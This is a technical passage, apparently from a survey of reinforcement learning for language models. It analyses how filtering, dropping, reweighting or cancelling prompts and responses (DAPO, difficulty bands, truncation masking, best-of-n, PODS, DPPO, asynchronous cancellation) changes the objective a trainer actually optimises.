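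Yu and colleagues tested two corrections, FP16 and exact single-token weights, on three mixture-of-experts models. Compared with no correction, FP16 changed the models' average benchmark scores by +0.03, +0.24 and +0.27 points, and exact weights changed them by +1.49, −0.36 and +0.46. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Their calibrated truncation raised the scores by 3.79, 1.33 and 1.62 points, so controlling the noise in the weights mattered more than choosing between FP16 and exact weights.

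Even perfect importance weights would estimate the gradient for the trainer's version of the model, while users usually receive responses from the sampler's version. In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that training should aim to improve the sampler's version. If the trainer and sampler use matched software, the two versions are the same.

Fixing the software before adding importance weights makes the most sense when the recorded probabilities are wrong. *vLLM V0 to V1* points out that a correction in the loss can compensate for faulty sampling software and make the training curves harder to interpret. A trainer can check the recorded probabilities and token numbers with little effort, then use importance weights for the mismatch that remains.

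## Does choosing prompts change the objective?

Even when every response comes from the current policy, the trainer must still select which groups of responses to use in the update. Many trainers do this after scoring, based on the number of correct responses in each group. Importance ratios do not reflect this informative selection, but with rewards of 0 and 1 it can only change how much weight each prompt gets.

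### What a group with m correct responses teaches

Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability p, and m of its G responses are correct. Let each response's baseline be the average reward of the other G − 1. A correct response then has an advantage of (G − m)/(G − 1), and a wrong one has −m/(G − 1).

Knowing m doesn't make the correct responses unusual. They are still fair draws from all the correct responses the model could write, and the same is true of the wrong ones. If s₊ and s₋ are the averages of ∇log π over correct and wrong responses, the group's expected gradient is

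(1/G) · [ m · (G − m)/(G − 1) · s₊ − (G − m) · m/(G − 1) · s₋ ] = m(G − m)/(G(G − 1)) · (s₊ − s₋)

The fraction depends on m, but the direction, s₊ − s₋, depends only on the prompt and the model. Since s₊ = ∇p/p and s₋ = −∇p/(1 − p), the direction equals ∇p/(p(1 − p)), the gradient of the log-odds of success. With G = 8, the fraction is 0.125 for a group with one correct response and 0.286 for a group with four, but for the same prompt and model, the average update has the same direction in both cases. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) derives a similar result for updates that use only the correct responses.

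A filter that keeps or drops whole groups according to m therefore changes how much weight a prompt gets, but not what the model learns from it. This no longer holds if the filter also depends on something else, such as length, or removes individual responses from a group.

Without a filter, the average of the fraction over all values of m is p(1 − p). This cancels the denominator of the direction and leaves ∇p, the ordinary policy gradient.

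### Dropping zero-variance groups

When m is 0 or G, the fraction is zero. Dynamic sampling, a feature of the GRPO variant DAPO, discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prompts Live on an Arc* that this leaves the objective unchanged and only scales the update by one divided by the share of usable groups. In the Arabic model's training run described earlier, fewer than half the groups were usable, which makes the average gradient about 2.1 times as large. Adam-family optimisers divide by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels most of that factor. The remaining effect is a less noisy update, which requires twice as much sampling.

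*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that dynamic sampling biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty. Dynamic sampling does change which prompts fill the batch. With G = 8, a prompt that the model solves half the time gives a usable group 99% of the time, and one that it solves 10% of the time does so 57% of the time. But the missing groups would contribute nothing to an unfiltered update either, so the two prompts have the same relative influence with or without the filter. The objection applies better to small groups in general, because a prompt with a 1% success rate produces eight failures 92% of the time, whether or not the trainer then filters them out.

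The rescaling result fails if a zero-variance group contributes to the gradient through anything other than its advantages. A KL penalty in the loss does this, because it applies even to prompts that the model always solves. If p is 0.99 for a prompt, the filter removes 92% of that prompt's groups, along with their penalty terms. Refilling the batch also increases the reward gradient without a matching increase in the penalty.

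Losses that average over all tokens in a batch are another exception. Suppose half the groups are usable and have 1,000-token responses, while the other half contain only 3,000-token failures. The failures add tokens to the denominator but contribute no gradient. Replacing them with more groups like the usable ones multiplies the update by four instead of two, and this factor varies with the response lengths in each batch. Dividing each response's term by its own length, as GRPO does, avoids this problem because it changes s₊ and s₋ but not the fraction in front.

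Whether skipping a group of failures changes the objective also depends on the baseline. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MaxRL, which averages ∇log π over the correct responses and subtracts its average over all responses, so a group with no correct responses still has a gradient. Skipping those groups, as MaxRL's practical version does, lowers the weight on a prompt with a 1% success rate from 7.7 to 6.8 when G = 8. MaxRL nevertheless worked better in the paper's experiments when those groups were skipped.

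### Difficulty bands

A narrower filter does change the objective. Suppose the trainer uses groups of 8 and keeps only groups with one to four correct responses. The table gives the average of m(G − m)/(G(G − 1)), counting discarded groups as zero, before any rescaling from refilling.

| Success rate | All groups | Zero-variance groups dropped | Only 1 to 4 correct | Share of gradient the band keeps |
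|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.164 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 1.6% |

The last column is the chance that six new responses would include at most three correct ones. Integrating this chance over the success rate p gives the objective that the band implies. Under this objective, raising a prompt's success rate from 0 to 0.5 is worth about four times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. The two improvements are worth the same under the ordinary objective.

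Survey weights could in principle undo this, because every prompt with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 can still pass the filter. The trainer would multiply a prompt's gradient by 1.5 if its success rate is 0.5 and by 63 if it is 0.9. But this would require knowing each prompt's success rate, and the few surviving groups from easy prompts would make the update very noisy.

Other methods choose prompts before sampling, based on each prompt's past success rate. Okonkwo and colleagues' result also applies to these methods, so a rule that makes a prompt's chance of selection depend on its success rate defines an objective. Selecting prompts from a fixed band of success rates corresponds to one fixed objective, which the developers could write down. A curriculum that moves towards harder prompts changes the objective during training.

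Permanent removal is more drastic. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) discards a prompt once more than 80% of its eight responses are correct, which means seven or eight. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.7 has a 26% chance of being discarded on a single visit. Its inclusion probability is then zero, so reweighting cannot restore it, even if the model later gets worse at it.

Bands are usually used for efficiency. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, note that m(G − m) is largest when half the responses are correct, and that many groups which survive zero-variance filtering have only one success or one failure. Their method changes the starting point instead of discarding the prompt. When most responses fail, it restarts the model partway through a successful response, and when most succeed, it restarts partway through a failed one. Only the newly generated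 tokens enter the loss. On software tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the baseline's best score in half the time and peaked at 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for the baseline. However, this method also changes the objective, because it trains the model to continue from partial responses chosen by their outcome.

### GRPO already weights prompts

Developers who use every group may still be weighting prompts unequally. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the fraction in the derivation becomes √(m(G − m))/G. As the group grows, its average approaches √(p(1 − p)), and the expected gradient becomes

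√(p(1 − p)) · ∇p/(p(1 − p)) = ∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 · arcsin √p)

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this is one case of a general rule. Each choice of advantage makes training maximise the average of some increasing function h(p) over the prompts. Plain rewards give h(p) = p, averaging over only the correct responses gives approximately log p, and GRPO gives approximately the arcsine function above.

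The arcsine objective gives more weight to changes in success rate near 0 and 1. Raising the rate from 0 to 0.1, or from 0.9 to 1, increases the objective 3.2 times as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.55. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes the same effect for individual responses. At a success rate of 0.1, a correct response has an advantage of 3 and a wrong one has −0.33. At 0.9, a correct response has an advantage of 0.33 and a wrong one has −3.

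Small groups weaken the effect. In the large-group limit, a given change in success rate counts 1.67 times as much at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.5, but with G = 8 the ratio is only 1.25. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, in groups of 8 with mixed rewards, the division scaled up advantages about 17% more for prompts labelled unlearnable than for easy prompts. But the unlearnable prompts contributed to an average of only 2.1 steps per run, compared with 5.3 for the easy ones.

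### Weights or more samples?

Training can emphasise hard prompts by giving their gradients larger weights or by sampling them more often. Xiong and colleagues treat a prompt's total weight as the product of its gradient weight and its sampling frequency. For the objective log p, where p is the prompt's success rate, the total weight should be proportional to 1/p, so a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 needs ten times the weight of one at 0.5.

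Eight responses to that prompt all fail 66% of the time, which leaves no gradient to multiply by ten. Drawing ten times as many responses and counting them all equally gives the prompt the same total weight and usually finds some successes, but it can use up the sampling budget on a few prompts. Xiong and colleagues compromise by splitting the factor of ten evenly between the two methods, drawing about 3.2 times as many responses and giving each 3.2 times the weight.

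Sampling more responses for a prompt increases its weight in the objective only if the trainer sums over responses. If the trainer averages over each prompt's responses, a larger group makes the estimate less noisy without changing the objective. Assuming a fixed sampling budget and gradients of similar size across prompts, noise for the log p objective, where p is a prompt's success rate, is lowest when the number of responses per prompt is proportional to √((1 − p)/p). For the ordinary objective, the best number is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5, so adaptive sampling doesn't have to favour hard prompts.

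Since p is unknown, another version of Reinforce-Ada keeps sampling until it has enough correct responses, or enough of both correct and incorrect ones. Stopping on a success biases the observed success rate upwards. If the true rate is 0.1 and sampling stops at the first correct response, the observed rate averages 0.26. Waiting for several successes reduces the bias.

### What does prompt selection gain?

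The gains from dropping zero-variance groups alone are small and inconsistent. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Xiong and colleagues measured an average benchmark score of 45.3% for GRPO with groups of 4 and 45.9% for DAPO. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), dropping these groups lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 71.2% to 70.6%. One would expect differences this small from a change that mostly rescales the step.

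Adaptive sampling did better in Xiong and colleagues' tests. The version that keeps sampling until it has both correct and wrong responses scored 47.6%, about the same as GRPO with groups of 16 (47.3%), but each step took 2.8 times as long as with groups of 4. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the score from 53.3% to 54.6% and took 1.6 times as long.

They also measured accuracy on 5,000 prompts from a hard training set, grouped by how often the base model solved them.

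| Base model's success rate | Prompts | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | Reinforce-Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 984 | 0% | 34.1% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Up to 0.2 | 3,082 | 8.9% | 46.4% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 870 | 29.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 65.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 63 | 61.5% | 68.7% | 55.8% | 71.5% |

DAPO did not hurt accuracy on hard prompts, but accuracy on easy prompts ended below where it started. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this drop occurred because DAPO discards prompts with high success rates. That explanation is doubtful, because GRPO also gets no reward gradient from all-correct groups, yet it still improved on the same prompts. However, their loss included a small entropy bonus, which the filter would affect. The drop may also be partly chance, since there were only 63 easy prompts.

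Zhang and Stratos tested a difficulty band on Qwen3-4B, keeping groups of 8 responses in which at most half were correct. DAPO scored 61.5% with the band and 61.8% with zero-variance filtering alone. Their own method, which contrasts the best responses in a group with the rest, scored 63.0% with the band and 58.9% without it. Removing nearly all the weight from easy prompts therefore made almost no difference to DAPO's average score. This may be because easy prompts had little influence to begin with, or because training on harder problems also helps with easier ones. The derivation does not cover such transfer between prompts.

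Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, filled up to three quarters of each batch with prompts that the model had recently solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated new responses to them. Accuracy rose faster than the baseline's at first, then levelled off, and the baseline caught up. In the two of three comparisons where they ran the baseline for longer, it levelled off about two points higher. They suspect that they reused the same prompts too often, so the plateau doesn't show that medium difficulty is a bad target.

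They also give a reason to distrust much of the evidence on prompt selection. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did at least as well when trained on the same 32 prompts at every step as when trained on the full set of 13,000. If the choice of prompts matters so little for that model, experiments on it can't show much about which selection rule is best. Xiong and colleagues found smaller gains in the same direction on Llama and Qwen3 models, which makes their result more credible.

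### Is reweighting a legitimate choice?

One argument for reweighting prompts is that equal weights are also a choice, since developers decide which prompts go into the dataset and their mixture isn't necessarily the right one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also argues for favouring hard prompts, on the grounds that supervised learning maximises the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer, and reinforcement learning doesn't do the same only because it can't differentiate through sampling. In the paper's experiments, its method, MaxRL, used repeated attempts at test time up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO.

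Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the plain success rate, and note that log p is not a true likelihood when a prompt has many correct responses. They also point out that the choice of h doesn't change the optimum if the model can learn to solve every prompt. The choice matters when limited model capacity or training steps force a tradeoff between prompts, as is normally the case. Zheng also finds no objective that is best in general, because the best one depends on the evaluation metric, how readily each prompt's success rate responds to training, and the noise.

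The stronger complaint is that developers often reweight prompts without knowing it. A team that keeps only groups with at most half their responses correct may think of this as saving computation, although it has nearly stopped training on prompts the model solves 90% of the time. Baroian and Berger warn that the model could then forget how to solve such prompts, since the objective no longer penalises mistakes on them. Developers may not see this in ordinary training curves, because the filter also removes those prompts from the batch. They can calculate the implied weights from the filter and the group size before training starts, and then track accuracy on an unfiltered set of prompts at each level of difficulty.

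## What happens when responses are dropped?

Keeping or discarding whole groups by their number of correct responses only changes how much each prompt counts, but removing individual responses from a group can also change what the model learns from the prompt. Trainers commonly remove responses that hit the length limit, failed, or received middling rewards, and the effect of each rule follows from the same identity.

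### A dropped response earns the baseline

A response with reward r adds (r − b)·∇log π to the update, where b is the baseline. This term is zero when r = b, so dropping a response from the loss has the same effect as keeping it and setting its reward to b.

If a filter keeps response y with probability κ(y), the average update is

Σ π(y) · κ(y) · (r(y) − b) · ∇log π(y) = Σ π(y) · (r̃(y) − b) · ∇log π(y)

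r̃(y) = κ(y) · r(y) + (1 − κ(y)) · b

The trainer then optimises r̃ instead of r, whether responses are dropped for finishing late, for misbehaviour, for an extreme importance ratio or for any other reason.

Suppose response D on the earlier toy prompt, which is correct and has probability 0.05, exceeds the length limit. The other three responses have a total probability of 0.95, of which 0.30 is for correct answers, so their average reward is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. If the trainer drops D and computes the baseline from the other three, the effect is the same as giving D a reward of 0.32 instead of 1. The average push on D's logit falls from +0.033 to zero. Counting D as a failure would make the push −0.015.

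Survey statisticians call this mean imputation, which replaces each missing answer with the average of the answers received. In the earlier travel survey, car owners sent 52% of the replies. Giving every household that didn't reply a 52% chance of owning a car leaves the estimate at 52%, while the true figure is 40%. Mean imputation is safe only if the missing households resemble those that replied. A trainer that filters responses after scoring them uses mean imputation even though it already has their real rewards.

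### Responses that reach the length limit

A response that runs out of tokens usually has no final answer and earns a reward of zero. DAPO drops these responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a zero reward would penalise reasoning that may have been correct but was cut off.

The effect of dropping responses depends on whether the trainer computes the baseline before or after dropping them. Suppose 60% of responses finish and half of those are correct. The table shows the effective reward under each treatment.

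| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Average gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every response | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drop unfinished ones, baseline from the whole group | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Drop unfinished ones, baseline from finished ones | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the last treatment, finishing a response brings no gain on average, and running out of tokens is better than giving a wrong answer. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this update follows the gradient of the average reward among finished responses. A model can raise that average by finishing only when it is likely to be right.

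Computing the baseline from the whole group restores part of the incentive to finish. In this example it restores 40%, the same as the share of unfinished responses. The incentive is therefore weakest when few responses run out of tokens, but the bias matters less then.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues tested the effect of dropping unfinished responses in PPO, which takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Without any filter, the reward collapsed repeatedly. When they dropped unfinished responses from the training of both the model and the critic, the reward among finished responses rose, but the unfinished share approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Dropping unfinished responses only from the model's update gave the highest overall reward, but two of three runs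 with different starting critics collapsed. The full EasyPPO method, which also changes how the critic learns, remained stable in all three.

Whether it helps to drop unfinished responses seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found a clear benefit in a first training stage with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In the last stage, at 32,000 tokens, the model did better and wrote more concisely without the filter. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found substantial benefits at 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 the filter made responses longer. However, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* notes that Skywork-OR1 saw no clear benefit at 8,000.

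The identity suggests that the token limit affects whether dropping unfinished responses helps. Dropping one makes its score more accurate if what it would have earned with more tokens is closer to the baseline than to zero. Many unfinished responses are probably sound reasoning cut short when the limit is tight, but more of them may be endless loops when it is generous. *Part I* reports that repetitive responses made up a growing share of the unfinished ones as training continued. If users will face the same limit, though, an unfinished response is worth nothing to them, so zero is the correct reward.

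*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on coding models, masks only a proportion of the unfinished responses by setting their advantage to zero. It excludes from this masking any response that gave a wrong answer or had started repeating itself. Masking 30% of the eligible responses made outputs lengthen about as fast as masking all of them, a larger effect than the formula for r̃ alone would suggest. With more masking, performance reached its first peak sooner, but the peak was lower and responses became less diverse.

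Another option is to penalize long responses explicitly in the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a penalty that starts at a safe length and grows steadily up to the length limit. Developers can then choose how heavily to penalize long responses instead of leaving that to the baseline.

### Keeping only the successes

Some trainers update only on correct responses. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, this doesn't change the gradient, because incorrect responses already contribute zero. If the trainer computes a baseline from the kept responses, the baseline is 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

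The remaining case is a baseline from the whole group. Let p be the model's success rate on the prompt. Since the average of ∇log π is ∇p/p over correct responses and −∇p/(1 − p) over wrong ones, the two kinds contribute

successes: p · (1 − b) · ∇p/p = (1 − b) · ∇p

failures: (1 − p) · (0 − b) · (−∇p/(1 − p)) = b · ∇p

Successes and failures contribute to the expected update in the same direction. When b is close to p, dropping the failures multiplies the expected update by about 1 − p, so the model learns almost as much as before from a hard prompt and very little from an easy one.

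In *EFRame*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) apply this filter only to hard prompts. If a small first group contains no correct response, their method samples a larger one, for example 20 responses at a temperature of 1.2. It computes advantages from the whole larger group and then drops every failure, which removes more than 95% of the extra responses. They argue that so many failures would otherwise drown out the few successes. The derivation only partly supports this argument. At a success rate of 5%, failures supply 5% of the expected gradient, but they also supply only about 5% of its variance if all responses have gradients of similar size. The clearer benefit is that the trainer avoids computing gradients for 19 out of 20 responses.

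Dropping failures also leaves only positive advantages. By the rule for entropy drift, sampling at temperature 1.2 would then flatten the model's distribution unless the learner uses the same temperature.

Many success-only methods divide by the number of successes instead of the group size, which gives the approximate log p objective described earlier. Davis and Recht show that sampling until a fixed number of correct responses appear gives log p exactly. Their formula also covers best-of-n training, which keeps only the highest-scoring of n responses and has no baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1, the kept response is a random success if the group has one. If the trainer skips groups without a success, the average update is

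(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) · ∇p/p

If the trainer keeps one failure from each such group instead of skipping the group, the average update is the same as for best of n − 1.

The table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies ∇p. The ratios between columns matter more than the values, because changing the learning rate can cancel a factor common to all columns. The last row is for a rule that keeps the most contrasting responses.

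| Responses kept | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successes, baseline from the whole group | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Best of 8, no baseline | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Most contrasting 4 of 16, baseline from those 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

With rewards of 0 and 1, then, these filters change only the weight on each prompt, but with graded rewards a filter can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose a model chooses equally often between a safe strategy that always earns 0.6 and a risky one that earns 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The risky strategy earns half as much on average, so a correct update gives its logit an average push of −0.075. But the best of eight responses is a risky one 73% of the time, because a single success beats every safe response. Training only on the best response therefore gives the risky strategy's logit an average push of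 +0.23. This improves the model if users will also generate eight responses and keep the best, but makes it worse if they will read only the first response.

### Keeping the most contrasting responses

A trainer may be able to generate more responses than it can compute gradients for. PODS, the method in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025), generates a large group and keeps the subset of a given size whose rewards have the highest variance. The paper proves that this subset always consists of some number of the highest-reward responses and some number of the lowest. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PODS computes its baseline within the kept subset.

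When rewards are 0 or 1, PODS keeps a balanced mix of successes and failures where it can, which gives extra weight to prompts with very high or very low success rates. The table's last row shows this for a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

With graded rewards, the rule can hide a difference between strategies. In the previous example, a group of eight might contain four safe responses, one risky success and three risky failures. The subset of four with the highest reward variance is the success and the three failures, so the rule keeps those. Their average reward is 0.25, and dropping the safe responses has the same effect as giving each of them a reward of 0.25 instead of 0.6. The advantages of the four risky responses add up to zero, so the update doesn't push the model towards either strategy, whereas an update on the full group would have pushed it towards the safe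 one.

CPPO drops responses with small advantages and, according to the survey, uses advantages from the whole group. This rule is safer because the reward of a response with a small advantage is already close to the baseline. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) also prunes responses with advantages near zero, but it treats responses with equal advantages as redundant as well. The identity doesn't justify this second rule, because two equal advantages can both be large.

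### Dropping at random and reweighting

All these filters are deterministic given the group's rewards and lengths, so positivity fails for any response that the rule always excludes. A trainer can still save computation by dropping responses at random, recording each one's probability κ of being kept, and weighting each kept response by 1/κ. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the trainer computes the advantages from the full group.

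Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, apply this Horvitz–Thompson weighting to tokens. Their framework, NAT, scores the complete response but computes gradients for only some of its tokens. One version keeps each token with probability 0.5 and doubles its weight. Another draws a random cut-off point and trains on everything before it. If the minimum cut-off is C and the response has T tokens, token t after C has inclusion probability

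κ_t = (T − t + 1)/(T − C + 1)

They compared both with a fixed rule that always keeps the first half. The table gives averages over five runs on Qwen3-8B.

| Tokens in the update | MATH | AIME 2024 | Peak memory | Update time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8% | 25.7% | 47.7 GB | 312 s |
| Random half, weighted | 76.8% | 24.5% | 47.8 GB | 312 s |
| Random prefix, weighted | 76.4% | 23.6% | 39.2 GB | 220 s |
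| First half, unweighted | 63.3% | 19.0% | 33.8 GB | 183 s |

The fixed rule lowered the MATH score by 13.5 points because it always dropped the second half of a response, where the model checks its work and states its answer. Keeping random tokens saved almost nothing on this model, because the trainer still has to process all the text before each kept token. Keeping a prefix of random length lets the trainer skip the text after the cut.

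A random prefix also gives very uneven weights. With C = 100 and a response of 1,100 tokens, the last token enters the update once in 1,001 draws on average, with a weight of 1,001. The expected squared weight, averaged over the tokens after C, is about 7.5, compared with 2 for the random half. Sang and colleagues conclude from overlapping confidence intervals that both weighted versions match full training. That test is lenient for their other model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the random prefix scored 17.0% on AIME 2024 and full training scored 25.9%.

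Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, apply the same idea to complete responses and to prompts. Their method, DPPO, works in this order:

1. Rank prompts by their average absolute advantage in the previous epoch, and prune those in the lower half with probability r_q before generating anything.
2. Generate a group for each remaining prompt and compute advantages from the whole group.
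3. Prune responses whose absolute advantage is no larger than the group's average, each with probability r_o.
4. Divide the contribution of whatever remains by its probability of being kept.

This design always keeps the responses with the largest advantages, so they never need a large weight. With both pruning rates at 90%, training Qwen3-4B on MATH took 58 GPU hours instead of 137, and accuracy rose from 77.0% to 80.2%.

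| Method, Qwen3-4B | What it drops | Weights for the drops | Average on six benchmarks | Speed relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nothing | – | 33.4% | 1× |
| CPPO | Responses | No | 31.6% | 1.35× |
| GRESO | Prompts | No | 35.1% | 2.31× |
| DPPO | Both | Yes | 36.8% | 2.37× |

CPPO's low score is consistent with bias from unweighted pruning, but GRESO does not use weights either, and it beat GRPO. Unbiasedness cannot explain DPPO's lead, since an unbiased estimate of GRPO's gradient from fewer responses should at best match GRPO. DPPO also packs several prompts into each sequence, which enlarges the batch and may explain some of its gain.

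The weights aren't exact in practice either. To reduce noise, the implementation prunes a fixed fraction of the candidates, rounded down, but still computes the weight from the nominal pruning probability. The experiments used groups of five responses. If one response is correct, the four failures are the candidates, and at a pruning rate of 90% the trainer removes three of them. If it picks them at random, each failure has a 1/4 chance of staying, so the correct weight is 4, but the formula gives 10. Failures then count 2.5 times as much as they should. Using the actual fraction pruned would fix this with no downside.

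### Why pairs of responses need their own probabilities

NAT and DPPO need only one probability per token or response because the full group has already fixed each advantage. If the trainer filters first and computes the baseline from what remains, each response's advantage depends on which others survived. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove an identity that shows what the weights must then be. If each response's baseline is the average reward of the others, GRPO's gradient is a sum over pairs:

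ĝ = 1/(G(G − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} (r_i − r_j) · (∇log π(y_i) − ∇log π(y_j))

Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic. Each term compares two responses and moves the model towards the one with the higher reward. A term survives the filter only if both responses do. The probability of that is the joint inclusion probability κ_ij, so an unbiased estimate must divide each surviving term by κ_ij:

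ĝ_kept = 1/(G(G − 1)) · Σ_{i<j, both kept} (r_i − r_j) · (∇log π(y_i) − ∇log π(y_j)) / κ_ij

The proof is the Horvitz–Thompson argument with pairs as the units. The probability of keeping both responses in a pair can't be determined from the probabilities of keeping each one. If the trainer keeps four of eight responses at random, each response has κ = 1/2, but each pair has κ_ij = 3/14, not 1/4, and needs a weight of 1/κ_ij ≈ 4.7. Since every pair in this example has the same chance of being kept, using the same wrong weight for all of them changes only the size of the update.

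Unequal chances can change its direction. Suppose four responses combine plan P or Q with checking or not checking:

| Response | Reward | Advantage in the full group |
|---|---|---|
| P, checks | 1 | +0.5 |
| P, doesn't check | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q, checks | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q, doesn't check | 0 | −0.5 |

Plan P and checking each add 0.5 to the reward. In the full group, the advantages of the responses with each feature add up to 0.5, so both features get equal credit. Suppose the trainer avoids near-duplicates by keeping one random response per plan. Each response is kept with probability κ = 1/2, so positivity seems to hold. But if the trainer computes the baseline from the two kept responses and doubles their weights, plan P still gets an average credit of 0.5 while checking gets only 0.25. Half of the evidence for checking came from comparing two responses with the same plan. The filter never keeps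 both responses in such a pair, so κ_ij is zero for those pairs and no weight can recover the comparison.

Computing the baseline before filtering solves the problem. Each response then has the advantage shown in the table, and a weight of 2 is enough to make the average update correct. This takes almost no extra compute when the trainer has already scored the whole group. Pair weights are useful mainly when the trainer drops responses before scoring them, for instance because scoring takes a lot of compute.

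Including a response's own reward in the baseline shrinks its advantage, and filtering before computing the baseline also makes the shrinkage differ between groups. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the factor as (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. If a filter leaves two responses in one group and eight in another, the factor is 1/2 for the first and 7/8 for the second, so the prompts that lost the most responses also count for less.

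## What do late, old and reused responses do?

The filters described so far mostly remove finished, scored responses. A trainer that doesn't wait for slow responses excludes them before they finish, so their scores remain unknown.

### Short responses finish first

Overlapping generation with training favours short responses at the start of a run. Suppose a sampler works on 100 responses at once and starts a new one whenever one finishes, and that half of all responses take one minute and half take ten. Almost 100 short responses finish before the first long one does, so the earliest batches contain only short responses. Later batches have the correct mix, as long as every response eventually reaches an update, because long responses by then finish as often as the sampler starts them.

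*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports this bias in early batches. Its system discards some early short responses and can limit how many responses from each dataset run at once. In a steady state, the number of responses a dataset finishes per hour is the number running divided by their average duration in hours. A dataset whose responses take six times as long as another's therefore needs six times as many running to supply an equal share of the batch.

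The rule for starting new prompts also matters. The DeepSeek team first launched a few extra batches and then added a full batch after each update, which made the training metrics oscillate severely. Starting a new prompt whenever a group finished made the system wait for each group's slowest response. The final version counts finished responses across all groups and starts the next prompt once the count reaches that prompt's group size.

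The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* warns that early batches of short responses could teach the model a false connection between length and reward. Its system therefore sorts its stock of finished responses by length, divides them into bins and draws the oldest response from each bin. This stratified sampling keeps each batch's mix of lengths close to that of the stock, but it can't add responses that haven't finished.

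### Cancelled responses

Some systems cancel the slowest responses before they finish. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal, where one response can include hundreds of tool calls. Their scheduler starts about 560 responses for a batch of 512, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. In one step it cancelled 48 of 561, or 8.6%. Because the batch was full, a count of completed responses did not reveal the problem. They report that the cancelled responses came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, but do not quantify the resulting bias.

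Importance ratios can't show this loss, just as they can't show filtering by reward. They leave out κ, which here is the chance that a response finishes in time, so every ratio in the batch can equal 1 while the hardest tasks are missing.

Losing 8.6% of responses has a limited effect on the overall average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the kept responses average 0.43, the average for all responses must be between 0.39 and 0.48. The effect on one kind of task can be far larger. If all 48 cancelled responses came from the hardest tenth of tasks, that tenth lost about 86% of its responses.

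During reinforcement learning, the model's score rose from 58% to 78% on medium-difficulty benchmark tasks, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. The cancellations may have contributed to this difference, although hard tasks would probably have improved less anyway.

A trainer could partly estimate κ from how long each cancelled response had been running. If half of recent steps lasted long enough for a 50-minute response to finish, a 50-minute response that reaches the batch should count double. Medical statisticians use similar weights to account for patients who leave a study early. The method fails for responses that need more time than any step allows. Yang and colleagues keep their cancellation rule for its speed and treat the loss of long tasks as an open trade-off.

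In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) postpone slow prompts instead of abandoning them. In most steps, their system starts 25% more prompts than it needs and keeps those that finish first. It queues the rest and runs them together in an occasional long step, without cancelling any. They argue that this changes only the order of the training data, and they report accuracy curves nearly identical to those of ordinary synchronous training. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) object in *ReFlow* that deferring long responses may change the data distribution.

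The argument about order holds for whole prompts but not for individual responses. In the short steps, RollPacker also generates 25% more responses per prompt than it needs and keeps the first to finish. With groups of eight, it generates ten and permanently discards the slowest two.

Suppose the model uses a slow method for 20% of its responses and a fast method for the rest, and the slow method succeeds 90% of the time while the fast one succeeds 50% of the time. With ordinary groups of eight, the average update to the slow method's logit is +0.056. If every slow response takes longer than every fast one, keeping only the first eight of ten responses to finish reduces the average update to +0.019, which still favours the better method but is two-thirds smaller. Similar overall accuracy doesn't rule out this effect, because a benchmark average can hide a shift from slow methods to fast ones.

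### From late to old

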